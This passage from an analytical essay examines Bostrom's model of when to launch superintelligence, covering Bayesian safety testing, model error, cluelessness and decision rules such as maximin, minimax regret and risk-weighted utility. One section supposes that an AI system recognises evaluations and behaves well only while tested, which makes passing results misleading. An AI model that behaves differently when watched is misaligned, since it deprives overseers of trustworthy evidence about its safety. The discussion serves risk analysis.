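Building the system quickly is good advice only if hurrying does no harm. In the model, rushed development leaves the starting risk unchanged, and researchers who had no time to prepare still make the same rapid progress once the system is ready. If hurrying raised the starting risk from 50% to about 55%, the plan would lose all of its advantage. The advice to wait before deploying the finished system needs a weaker assumption, that researchers learn a lot from studying it, and seems much better supported.

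### Launching when the tests look good

Averaging over the possible risks finds the best launch date for people who will learn nothing more, but it doesn't show how much they could gain by learning. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 99%, with safety progress of 10% a year. Waiting 9.4 years gives each person 910 expected life-years. If people could find out which risk they faced, they would launch now at 1% and wait almost 16 years at 99%, which would raise the average to 1,083 life-years, a gain of 173 per person.

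Bostrom adds imperfect tests to the model with a burst of progress. Nobody knows the risk when the system becomes ready, and each of his seven values is equally likely. Researchers run a test each time safety work has reduced the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe fails a test 30% of the time.

After each test, people update their beliefs with Bayes' rule. They multiply the probability of each possible level of risk by the chance of getting that test result at that level, then rescale the probabilities to add up to one. By the first test, after about two months, safety work has cut the average risk from 50% to 40%. A pass lowers it to 24%, because safe systems pass more often, and a failure raises it to 64%. If the system also passes the second test, about five months later, the average falls to 13%. Even then, there is a 22% chance that the system's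 risk was 50% or more when it became ready.

At each step the decision-maker can launch or keep waiting. Bostrom works backwards from the end of a long period to find the better choice for every combination of date and beliefs. The result is a policy in which the launch date depends on the evidence. If the system is ready now and the later progress is 5% a year, the average wait is 1.4 years when the true starting risk is 1%, 4.9 years when it is 50% and 8.6 years when it is 95%. Someone who knew that the risk was 1% would launch immediately, so the 1.4-year wait is due to uncertainty about the risk.

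The next table compares this policy with the best fixed pause for four of his eight scenarios. The 5% or 10% is the yearly progress both before the system is ready and in the five years after the burst.

| Scenario | Pause without tests | Average pause with tests | Risk at launch without tests | Risk at launch with tests | Gain in expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready now, 5% | 3.9 years | 5.1 years | 22.9% | 20.6% | 3.6% |
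| Ready now, 10% | 6.3 years | 4.2 years | 15.4% | 16.9% | 3.0% |
| Ready in 5 years, 5% | 1.3 years | 3.2 years | 20.2% | 17.3% | 1.3% |
| Ready in 20 years, 10% | 4 months | 3 months | 4.2% | 4.2% | 0.1% |

Tests can lengthen or shorten the pause. They can even raise the average risk at launch, because they let people launch systems that look safe sooner. Bostrom attributes the small gains from testing to tests that are rare and not very sensitive. In the first scenario, only four take place in the first six years. But even a perfect test on the first day would gain only about 5.8% in that scenario, so the weaker tests already provide more than half of the possible benefit.

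Without tests, and with the seven risks equally likely, the table gives a pause of 3.9 years for a system that is ready now. It should give 1.3 years, the same as for a known 50% risk, because only the average risk matters when the pause is fixed. Bostrom says that his tables with and without testing aren't directly comparable because people know the risk in one and not in the other, but that can't explain this difference. The pauses without tests in all eight scenarios match the formula if life after a launch is no better than now and people have no aversion to risk, so Bostrom seems to have calculated them with simpler settings than the rest of the model. This doesn't affect the case for testing, but it means the pauses in the two sets of tables aren't comparable.

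### What if the AI recognises the test?

Real tests may be much less informative than those in Bostrom's model, where a dangerous system behaves the same whether or not it is being watched. Real AI models can often tell when they are being evaluated, so a dangerous one might behave well only during tests.

Suppose a system recognises half of the tests it would have failed and passes them by behaving well. Two passes then lower the average risk only to 24%, but evaluators unaware of this would put it at 13%. If the system recognised every test, passes would provide no information and the average risk would stay at 32%, the level that safety work alone had reached.

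Misleading tests can be worse than none, because people may launch a system because of the results. Evidence that doesn't depend on the system's behaviour, such as a reading of its internal workings, could help. More tests of the same kind wouldn't, since a system that recognises one will probably recognise the next. A failed test is still informative, because a system hiding its faults would have tried to pass.

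Bostrom adds that tests are valuable only if decision-makers let the results change what they do. Some evidence on this point is encouraging. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, Anthropic voluntarily withheld its Mythos model, and in June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, though only after their release. The institute's median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds.

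### A chance that the model is wrong

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argued in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) that anyone who calculates a small risk should also ask how likely the calculation is to be mistaken. If A stands for the argument being sound, the probability of a disaster X is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Scientists usually report only P(X | A), the risk if their argument is sound. One of the paper's examples is the American Castle Bravo bomb test of 1954. The designers assumed that one isotope of lithium would hardly react, and the explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as they predicted.

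Suppose that after years of work developers calculate a 0.5% risk for a launch. If there is one chance in ten that their reasoning is flawed, and the risk is 20% in that case, the overall risk is

0.9 × 0.005 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 2.45%

which is nearly five times their figure. More work based on the same reasoning would reduce only the 0.5%. In the timing model this has the same effect as a chance that safety work achieves nothing, so it makes the launch more dangerous but also gives less reason to wait for it. Someone who distrusts the developers' reasoning should want independent checks more than extra years.

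The timing model can be wrong too. Its constant death rate is a mistake, and correcting it lengthens the best wait at a 20% risk from eight months to about a decade. A defender of expected value can include such errors only once someone has described them, because nobody can assign a probability to a mistake they haven't thought of. To include the possibility that today's risk is 90% rather than 20%, for example, they could give it a one in ten chance, which makes the average risk 27% and the best wait 3.5 years.

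The possibility of finding mistakes in the calculation favours some delay, provided that somebody is looking for them and that a pause doesn't turn into a permanent ban. A launch that kills everyone is final, whereas people who have waited too long can still launch, though those who died in the meantime can't benefit. Because of this difference, unknown mistakes don't simply cancel, even if they are as likely to favour speed as delay.

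### Cluelessness

In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes two kinds of ignorance about the distant effects of our actions. In the first, we have no more reason to expect the effects to be bad than good, so we can ignore them. For example, helping someone across a road may change who meets whom, and so who is born centuries later. In the second, which she calls complex cluelessness, we have specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no clear way to weigh them.

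A pause in AI development belongs in the second group. It might bring money and talent into safety research, or it might push AI development into secret military projects. Being unable to compare these possibilities doesn't mean they cancel out.

Andreas Mogensen draws a stronger conclusion in *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021). He supposes that our evidence supports a range of probabilities, and that one act is better than another only if it has the higher expected value across the whole range. If we also care impartially about all future effects, we may be unable to say that giving to the Against Malaria Foundation does more good than giving to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children.

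His standard leaves many questions open when applied to the basic model. With progress of 10% a year, launching now is better than waiting ten years if the risk today is below 29%, and worse if above. Someone whose evidence supports anything from 5% to 90% can't rank those two options.

She can still rule out some dates, though fewer than she could with a single probability. At a 90% risk the best wait is 15 years, and at any lower risk it is shorter, so waiting 20 years is worse than waiting 15 at every probability in her range. But if the rate of progress could be anything from 1% to 50% a year, the best wait could be as long as 26 years, and she could rule out far fewer dates.

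Counting only living people excludes the effects on later generations, but the calculation still depends on predictions about the distant future, because Bostrom gives each living person 1,400 years of life. Predicting how a launch this decade will affect someone's life in the year 3000 is about as hard as predicting how it will affect her descendants.

### Tiny probabilities and enormous values

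Using expected value raises another problem when a possible outcome is vast. The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas (2024) imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. He keeps offering new tickets, each giving ten times as many years with a slightly lower probability. Every exchange raises her expected number of years almost tenfold. After 5,000 exchanges, she has a 0.7% chance of an unimaginably long life, and will otherwise die at once.

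In the choice between launching now and never launching, a long enough life after success justifies any risk short of certain death. The choice of launch date is much less exposed to this problem, because in the basic model even an endless life after success barely changes the best date.

Huge values can just as easily count against launching. If there were a one-in-a-thousand chance of living ten million years without superintelligence, never launching would be worth 10,000 expected years, more than the 1,400 from a launch that was certain to succeed. A small chance of terrible outcomes has a similar effect. If one failed launch in a million gave everyone 1,400 years at a quality of −1 million, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97% to 49%. The result then depends on which remote possibilities the calculation includes.

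Bostrom excludes most of them by limiting himself to mundane considerations. He notes that expected lifespan might otherwise be infinite both with and without superintelligence, and expected value can't rank two infinite totals.

One common remedy is to cap the value of a life. The devil's offers then eventually stop being attractive, but anyone close to the cap must refuse to take even a tiny risk for an enormous extension of life. Another is to ignore probabilities below some cutoff. This also works, but the cutoff is arbitrary, and a serious danger can disappear from the calculation if someone divides it into enough small ones that each fall below it. Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory has some implausible implication in these cases, which is a reason to distrust any conclusion that depends on the most extreme outcomes, whichever date it favours.

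### Every date implies a probability

Defenders of the calculation can reply that people who refuse to estimate the risk still have to choose. Launching now, waiting ten years and banning superintelligence each make sense only under some assumption about the danger. Running the basic model backwards, with progress of 10% a year, gives the risk at which each length of wait would be best.

| Chosen wait | Risk today that would make it best |
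|---|---|
| None | 18.6% or less |
| 5 years | 32% |
| 10 years | 53% |
| 15 years | 90% |

Someone who calls the risk unknowable but supports launching now is acting as if it were below 18.6%, and critics can ask her to justify that assumption. It is easier to judge whether a risk is above or below a given level than to estimate it exactly.

The reply has limits. The people who bet on Ellsberg's urn also had to choose, and no single probability fits their choices. A choice of date also depends on values, not just beliefs. Someone who supports a ten-year wait may think that the risk is 53%, or may think that it is 20% and care about humanity's survival as well as her own years of life. Even when we can infer a probability from a choice, the choice isn't evidence that the probability is correct. If a government launched superintelligence tomorrow, we could infer that it had acted as if the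 risk were below 18.6%, but we would be no closer to knowing whether the risk was that low.

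## Do other decision rules give better guidance?

Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing without settled probabilities, but they have not agreed on one. Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) explains that American regulators can weigh costs and benefits when they know roughly how likely each harm is, but they too have no consensus method for catastrophes whose probability they can't estimate.

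We can compare the rules by asking whether each one gives an answer, whether that answer depends on arbitrary choices, whether people who follow the rule would keep to their plan as time passes, and whether following it respects those at risk.

### One table and three rules

Suppose safety improves by 10% a year and the risk from launching today could be 1%, 20% or 80%. The table gives the expected life-years of a person alive today.

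| Option | Risk today is 1% | Risk today is 20% | Risk today is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 1,386 | 1,120 | 280 |
| Wait ten years | 1,095 | 1,023 | 795 |
| Never launch | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The first row is the chance of success multiplied by 1,400 years. For the second row, 77.9% of people live to see the launch, and on average people live 8.8 of the ten years before it. A decade of safety work leaves 0.9^10, or 34.9%, of the original risk, so a risk of 80% falls to 27.9%. That gives

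8.8 + 0.779 × (1 − 0.279) × 1,400 = 795 life-years

The simplest rule gives each case equal weight and picks the option with the highest average. Maximin picks the option whose worst result is best. The statistician Abraham Wald took the idea from game theory. *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis* explains that the decision-maker guards against uncertainty by treating it as an opponent, called Nature, who always makes the most damaging move.

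Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. An option's regret is the gap between its outcome and the best outcome available in the same case. For example, if the risk turns out to be 80%, launching now yields 280 life-years when the best option would have yielded 795, so the regret is 515.

| Rule | Launch now | Wait ten years | Never launch |
|---|---|---|---|
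| Highest average | 929 | **971** | 40 |
| Best worst case (maximin) | 280 | **795** | 40 |
| Smallest maximum regret | 515 | **291** | 1,346 |
| *Without the 80% case:* | | | |
| Highest average | **1,253** | 1,059 | 40 |
| Best worst case (maximin) | **1,120** | 1,023 | 40 |
| Smallest maximum regret | **0** | 291 | 1,346 |

All three rules favour waiting if the 80% case is included and launching now if it is left out. The choice of cases therefore affects the result more than the choice of rule.

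Waiting ten years beats launching now whenever today's risk is above 29.5%. Each rule in effect reduces the list of risks to one number and favours waiting if that number is higher than 29.5%. With equal weights, the number is the average, 33.7%. With maximin, it is the highest risk on the list, 80%, and with minimax regret, it is the midpoint between the lowest and the highest, 40.5%. If the most dangerous case were 50% instead of 80%, the three numbers would be 23.7%, 50% and 25.5%, and only maximin would favour waiting.

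Equal weights also make the result depend on which cases are included. If someone adds cases of 5% and 10% to the original three, the average falls to 23.2% and the rule favours launching now, although nobody has learned anything about the danger. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, calls equal weighting essentially arbitrary, since ignorance gives no reason to think the cases equally likely.

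Maximin is just as sensitive to a single extreme case. Suppose the list also includes a 99% risk that safety work cannot reduce. People can then expect 14 years if they launch now, 20 if they wait and 40 if they never launch, so maximin favours never launching. Waiting still has the highest average and the smallest maximum regret.

Sunstein suggests a test that sometimes makes all of these rules unnecessary. If regulators know only a range of possible harms, they can check whether the whole range lies on one side of the break-even point. Someone who is sure the risk is between 5% and 25% needs no more information to prefer launching now to waiting ten years. The test does not help with a range from 1% to 80%, because that range includes the break-even point.

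The recommended waits differ more when people can choose any date. With the original three cases, equal weights give a wait of 5.6 years, minimax regret 5.1 and maximin 13.8. The maximin wait is the longest because it is the best wait for someone certain that the risk is 80%.

### Using a range of probabilities

Some rules start from the whole set of probabilities that the evidence allows. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2025) discusses one such rule, the philosopher Isaac Levi's E-admissibility. It keeps every option that has the highest expected value under at least one probability in the set. If the evidence allows any weighting of the three original cases, the rule eliminates never launching but keeps both launching now and waiting ten years, so it doesn't settle which of those two to choose.

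A stricter rule, gamma-maximin, finds each option's lowest expected value across the set of probabilities and picks the option whose lowest value is highest. If any weighting is allowed, the lowest values are those in the 80% column, so the rule favours waiting, as ordinary maximin does. Stewart considers first removing options that are not best under any probability, then applying gamma-maximin to the rest. This also favours waiting.

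Gamma-maximin is less extreme than maximin when people know something about the probabilities. Suppose they agree to give the 80% case a weight of at most 15%, and the remaining weight could all go to the 20% case. The average risk is then at most 29%, and the rule favours launching now. If the limit is 16% instead, the average could reach 29.6%, and the rule favours waiting. People who can't name a single probability may find it just as hard to set an exact limit.

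### The worst that can actually happen

The maximin comparisons so far have used expected values, which already include the chance of a failed launch. Applying maximin to final outcomes gives a different answer. The worst outcome of any launch, now or in ten years, is that everyone dies at once. Without a launch, eight billion people die over many decades, and others take their place. Maximin therefore rules out launching at any date, even if the risk of extinction is one in a trillion.

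Maximin gives an individual no reason to prefer any option, because her worst outcome is the same whatever humanity does. She could die this afternoon in a failed launch or, if nobody launches anything, in a car crash.

The difference between the two results depends on treating humanity as a single patient who survives as long as some people do, and on assuming that humanity is safe without superintelligence. If a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could kill everyone, never launching has the same worst outcome as launching, and maximin gives humanity no guidance either. Supporters of precaution usually set aside threats that are merely conceivable. Hopster, who defends a precautionary rule for climate policy, observes that scholars in the field agree that harm must be a realistic possibility. The result for humanity would then depend on whether extinction from other causes counts as realistic.

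Critics often object that maximin makes sense only for people with infinite aversion to risk. Sunstein thinks this is wrong when nobody can assign probabilities, because the objection depends on people knowing how unlikely the worst case is. But if developers had good evidence that the chance of the worst case was one in a trillion, the objection would be right, and refusing to launch because of that risk would be absurd.

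### When is precaution reasonable?

Under precautionary principles, people should guard against serious harm before they have proof that it will happen. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to specify when this means avoiding the worst case. Sunstein quotes his example of a choice between two options, one that brings either $100 or being shot and another that brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, you should take the second option, because an extra $50 isn't worth the possibility of being shot.

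Gardiner borrows three conditions from Rawls, who had used maximin in his theory of justice:

- People have no reliable probabilities.
- They care little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that they could hardly accept.

He adds that the threat must be realistic. Superintelligence nearly meets the condition about probabilities, though people who can narrow the risk to a range know something about how likely it is. Extinction is clearly an outcome people could hardly accept.

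The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. For someone who wants a much longer life, a permanent ban would mean giving up most of what she could hope for. It would not guarantee her a minimum either, since if she is 85 she may have only a few years left. Bostrom stresses that the baseline is not safe. With 62 million people dying every year, the status quo does not look cautious to those who will die soon. On the person-affecting view, Gardiner's conditions don't justify a ban unless people place little value on extra years, as Haggstrom suspects most do.

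On the impersonal view, a long pause fits the conditions much better, since future generations would lose so little from a few decades of delay. Precaution on their behalf therefore supports waiting for a safer launch, but not a permanent ban, which might deprive them of most of what they could have had.

Sunstein's own conditions similarly depend on how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and what people would lose by avoiding it. In the table, waiting ten years instead of launching now gains 515 life-years if the risk is 80% and loses at most 291 if it is low. By this rough comparison, waiting is reasonable even without probabilities. Under a permanent ban, people could lose over a thousand life-years each, and the ban would avoid only outcomes that waiting would already make much less likely.

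In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) called the rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, though attractive in some cases of real uncertainty. He warned that technologies can offer "miracles", very large benefits of low or unknown probability, as well as worst cases. In 2024 he still gave weight to miracles, but concluded that strong protective measures are reasonable when a catastrophe is possible, its probability is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he named artificial intelligence as one example. This conclusion helps less with the timing of superintelligence, because the main protective measure under discussion is itself waiting to learn more.

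Sunstein also points out that a society facing many uncertain catastrophes could spend everything on preventing one of them. He prefers the compromise people chose in experiments on distributing income, which was to raise the average as much as possible while letting nobody fall below a minimum. A comparable rule for superintelligence would maximise life-years without ever launching at a risk above some cap. With a cap of 1% and a starting risk of 20% that falls by the usual 10% a year, people would wait 28 years. Each could then expect about 700 life-years, 37% fewer than at the best launch date for people now alive. The cap is easy to understand, and easy to enforce if people can measure the risk, but choosing 1% rather than 5% is a judgement about how much life to give up for safety.

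### Can precaution be consistent?

Stewart proves that some precise versions of the precautionary principle conflict with very modest requirements on choice. One version rejects whichever of two options is more likely to cause a catastrophe, and rejects neither if they are equally likely to cause one.

Suppose two ways of launching superintelligence each have a 10% chance of catastrophe. The first has a 9% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of centuries of misery. For the second, the figures are reversed. If misery is worse than extinction, people should choose the first, but the principle permits either.

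Another version rejects an option only if it is sufficiently more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anyone who would accept such an increase in risk even once, for any benefit, has to reject this version. Stewart does not assume that people can compare every pair of outcomes or assign exact probabilities, so defenders of precaution can't reply that their principle is meant for cases where such comparisons are impossible. They could still say that no benefit justifies a sufficiently greater risk of catastrophe. Someone who says this about superintelligence would have to accept any number of deaths from delay in exchange for a sufficient reduction in risk.

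The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* covers rules for choosing between options as well as principles about standards of evidence and procedure, such as shifting the burden of proof to those who want to introduce a technology. *There is no core to precaution* argues that no single rule or formula can capture precaution. Requiring developers to show that a system is safe before launch would avoid Stewart's results, since it does not rank launch dates. But someone would still have to decide how strong the proof must be, and a demand for near certainty could amount to a permanent ban.

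### Giving bad outcomes more weight

People can also be cautious when they know the probabilities. In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, the philosopher Lara Buchak distinguishes ambiguity aversion, which means deciding pessimistically because the probabilities are unclear, from risk avoidance, which means giving worse outcomes more weight even if the probabilities are clear.

Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility deals with the second. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, explains it with a birdwatcher called Sheila. At one nature reserve she is certain to see 49 new species. At another, she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. Each new species gives her the same pleasure, so the second reserve has a higher expected value, 50 against 49. Yet it seems sensible for her to choose the first.

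To calculate risk-weighted utility, start with the worst outcome and add each possible improvement, multiplied by R(p), where p is the chance of doing at least that well. The function R represents a person's attitude to risk. With R(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. With R(p) = p^1.5, a moderately cautious function that Pettigrew uses, the second reserve is worth

0 + 0.5^1.5 × 100 = 35

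and Sheila should take the certain 49. Diminishing marginal utility, discussed earlier, makes the hundredth bird worth less than the first. Buchak's function leaves the birds' value alone and changes how much a chance of seeing them counts.

With the same function, a launch today at a 20% risk is worth 0.8^1.5 × 1,400, or 1,002 life-years, instead of 1,120. The highest acceptable risk in a choice between launching now and never launching falls from 97.1% to 90.7%, or to 83% with a more cautious function, R(p) = p².

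The effect on the launch date depends on whether the gamble is an individual's or humanity's. For an individual, dying during the wait and dying in a failed launch both mean missing a very long life. However cautious she is, she should choose roughly the date that gives her the best chance of reaching a successful launch, and the stopping level stays at 18.6%. A planner who treats humanity's total life-years as one gamble can predict the number of deaths during the wait, so the planner counts them as a nearly certain loss and only the launch as a risk. With R(p) = p^1.5, the planner's stopping level falls to 13.2%, and the best wait for a 20% risk grows from eight months to 3.9 years.

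### Could risk aversion favour extinction?

Pettigrew applied Buchak's theory to the distant future. He supposes that humanity has a one in 100,000 chance of a billion years of great happiness and a one in ten million chance of a billion years of equally great misery. Otherwise, people either go extinct within a century or have a future of middling value. Preventing extinction makes the happy and the miserable future more likely in the same proportion. Since the happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one, someone who maximises expected value should try to prevent extinction.

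With R(p) = p^1.5, the weights change to

- Long happy future: 0.00001^1.5 = 0.00000003
- Long miserable future: 1 − 0.9999999^1.5 = 0.00000015

Misery now has almost five times the weight of happiness, so a moderately cautious person who cares about total happiness should prefer to make extinction more likely. Pettigrew leaves open whether to accept this conclusion, but he expects many readers to reject the assumptions about value instead.

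The result shows that risk aversion does not consistently favour either an earlier or a later launch. If extinction is the worst possible outcome of a launch, greater risk aversion favours delay. But if a launch could also lead to permanent misery, avoiding misery may matter more than avoiding extinction, and the calculation then depends on probabilities that are even harder to estimate than the chance of extinction.

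In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) answer that people who fear a miserable future should work on its likely causes, such as permanent totalitarianism. For the same reduction in the chance of misery, it is better to raise the chance of good futures than the chance of extinction, whatever one's attitude to risk. They add that any realistic attempt to hasten extinction could make misery more likely, for instance by spreading weapons. This is a strong reply to Pettigrew's practical conclusion, though someone with no way of reducing misery directly would still face his original choice.

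### Whose attitude to risk?

A rule that allows for different attitudes to risk needs a way to choose one attitude for everybody. Buchak proposes that when we decide for someone whose attitude we don't know, we should use the most cautious reasonable attitude. Pettigrew prefers to combine the attitudes of everyone affected, giving extra weight to cautious people. He imagines eight climbers roped together, whose leader must decide alone whether to attempt a dangerous stretch. Five would go on and three would turn back, but Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back.

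Kowalczyk and Venkatesh suggest a simpler explanation, a duty not to expose people to a serious risk of harm without their consent. This also explains why a surgeon may perform a risky operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even if the surgeon doesn't know how cautious the patient is. If this explanation is right, the climbers are a better comparison for superintelligence than the heart patient, because most of the climbers have not been asked.

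Combining people's attitudes to risk becomes harder when a decision also affects who will exist. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh describe a couple who could have a cautious child now or a bold child later. The cautious child would face a gamble between a very happy and a very unhappy life, while the bold child would have a safe but merely satisfactory one. Whichever child they have, that child's attitude to risk favours the other choice. The launch date would change who is born afterwards, so later generations' attitudes cannot determine when the launch should happen.

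People can divide their resources instead of putting them all behind one launch date. In *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, Buchak shows that aversion to risk or ambiguity can be a good reason to divide money among several charities, whereas someone maximising expected value would give it all to the most promising one. A cautious government could likewise fund safety research in case the launch is dangerous and longevity medicine in case it has to be delayed.

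### Plans that work tolerably in most models

Analysts who use robust decision making, an approach associated with the American policy institute RAND, look for a plan that is good enough under many different assumptions rather than the best plan. They run each plan through a large number of models, find where it fails and then try to repair it.

A small version uses nine models, each combining a risk today of 1%, 20% or 80% with safety progress of 1%, 10% or 50% a year. A plan passes in a model if it provides at least a given share of the life-years that the best date would. The table counts the models in which each plan passes.

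| Share of the best result required | Launch now | Wait five years | Wait ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| 85% | 7 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| 90% | 5 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

Waiting five years is never far from the best choice, so it does well when the standard is modest. If the standard is 90% of the possible life-years, launching now meets it more often than any other choice, but falls far short in some models. When the risk is 80% and safety improves by 50% a year, for example, launching now provides only 23% of the possible life-years.

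The method gives a useful answer, but that answer depends on the standard and the list of models. Counting passes also treats the nine models as equally important, which brings back the problem with equal weights. The method's main advantage is that it shows where a plan goes wrong. The five-year wait does worst when the risk is 80% and progress is 10% a year, so a better plan might extend the wait if early tests suggest those conditions hold. Bostrom's policy of launching or waiting according to test results is a plan of this kind, though he calculates it by maximising expected utility.

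### A parliament of moral theories

Some disagreements about the launch date are about values, so evidence about AI will not resolve them. Bostrom and Ord have proposed handling moral uncertainty with an imaginary parliament. Each ethical theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely we think it is to be correct, and the delegates bargain and vote. Bostrom has described the person-affecting view as a possible caucus in such a parliament.

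Suppose today's risk is 20%, safety improves by 10% a year and the parliament has 100 seats. The delegates' preferred dates come from earlier calculations.

| View | Seats | Preferred wait |
|---|---|---|
| Only people alive today count | 40 | 8 months |
| Humanity's survival matters as much as long lives for everyone alive | 30 | 7 years |
| All possible future people count equally, with other extinction risks of 0.1% a year | 30 | 29 years |

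If each delegate votes for whichever of two dates is closer to the one they prefer, the seven-year wait wins, because a majority prefers it to either alternative. Averaging the preferred dates, weighted by seats, would give a wait of 11 years. If the first group had 51 seats, it could impose its eight-month wait on everyone else. To prevent this, Bostrom suggested that delegates should bargain as if each option's chance of winning were proportional to its votes, so that even a small group has something to trade.

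Bargaining could produce a better result than a vote or an average. Delegates for the living might accept a longer wait in return for heavy spending on medicine and cryonics, which would reduce what people lose by waiting. If the other delegates secured much faster safety progress, even the living could prefer a longer wait, as in the earlier example.

The parliament also keeps the enormous number of possible future people from determining the result, as they would if we added up the values each theory assigns. But nobody knows how to measure the probability that an ethical theory is correct, so two people acting in good faith could allot the seats differently, and one could get a wait of eight months and the other a wait of 29 years.

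### Keeping to the plan

A rule is of little use if it requires repeatedly changing the date for no good reason. Maximising expected value avoids this problem, as explained earlier, and so does maximin over the three cases.

Minimax regret does not give better guidance, because recalculating it later can postpone the launch even if nobody has learned anything new. At the start it gives a wait of 5.1 years, which balances the regret of launching too late if the risk is low against the regret of launching too early if it is high. After 5.1 years, nobody can launch any earlier, so the lost years no longer count as regret, and repeating the calculation gives a further wait of 2.5 years. People who kept recalculating would postpone the launch until 13.8 years after the start, the same date that maximin gives.

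An option's maximum regret also depends on which other options are available, even if nobody chooses them. In the three original cases, if the only choices are launching now and waiting 20 years, launching now has the lower maximum regret, at 502 compared with 522. Adding the option of waiting 14 years raises the figure for launching now to 538 and leaves the figure for waiting 20 years unchanged, so waiting 20 years then has the lower maximum regret of the two.

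Decision rules that use sets of probabilities can fail when new evidence arrives. In Ellsberg's urn, someone using gamma-maximin prefers betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow", because the odds of the first bet are known. If she then learns that the ball is not yellow, her bet wins only on black and she would rather have bet on red, a reversal she could have predicted before the draw.

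Risk-weighted utility can cause similar reversals. Suppose a patient has a 98% chance of living ten more years whatever she does. Otherwise, she will have to choose between ten certain years and a coin toss between 50 years and immediate death. With R(p) = p^1.5, a plan to accept the coin toss is worth 9.9 years and a plan to refuse it is worth ten, so she plans to refuse. If the choice arises, the coin toss is worth 17.7 years and she accepts. A government with this attitude to risk could promise not to launch in an emergency and then want to break its promise when one came. It could bind itself in advance, but it would then have to enforce a decision it no longer agreed with.

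The next table applies the four questions to each rule.

| Rule | Does it give an answer? | Main arbitrary choice | Is the plan stable? | How does it treat those at risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, equal weights | Yes | How to divide up the cases | Yes | Counts everyone's years equally |
| Maximin over cases | Yes | The most dangerous case | Yes, without new evidence | Protects them if the danger is high |
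| Maximin over final outcomes | For humanity, but not for individuals | Which outcomes are realistic | Yes, while those stay the same | Ignores deaths from delay |
| Minimax regret | Yes | The extreme cases and the list of dates | No | Weighs both kinds of mistake |
| Sets of probabilities | Sometimes only a shortlist | The limits of the range | Not always | Leaves room for people to choose from the shortlist |
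| Gardiner's precaution | Only if his conditions hold | What counts as a small gain | Changes if the conditions do | Favours those with little to gain |
| Risk-weighted utility | Yes | The risk function and whose gamble it is | Not always | Can reflect their own caution |
| Robust decision making | Usually | The standard and the list of models | Yes, if people fix the triggers in advance | Can include them in setting the standard |
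| Moral parliament | Yes, once it has a voting procedure | The number of seats | Changes with moral opinion | Represents theories, not people |

Several of these rules make clear what people would have to consent to, though none of them obtains that consent. Experts can't agree on the probability of catastrophe, so it would be hard to hold a vote on it. Citizens could more easily vote on a maximum acceptable risk, on how much of their life expectancy they would give up for safety, or on which test results should stop a launch. An elected government could write those limits into law before a system was ready, when nobody yet knew how long they would delay the launch.
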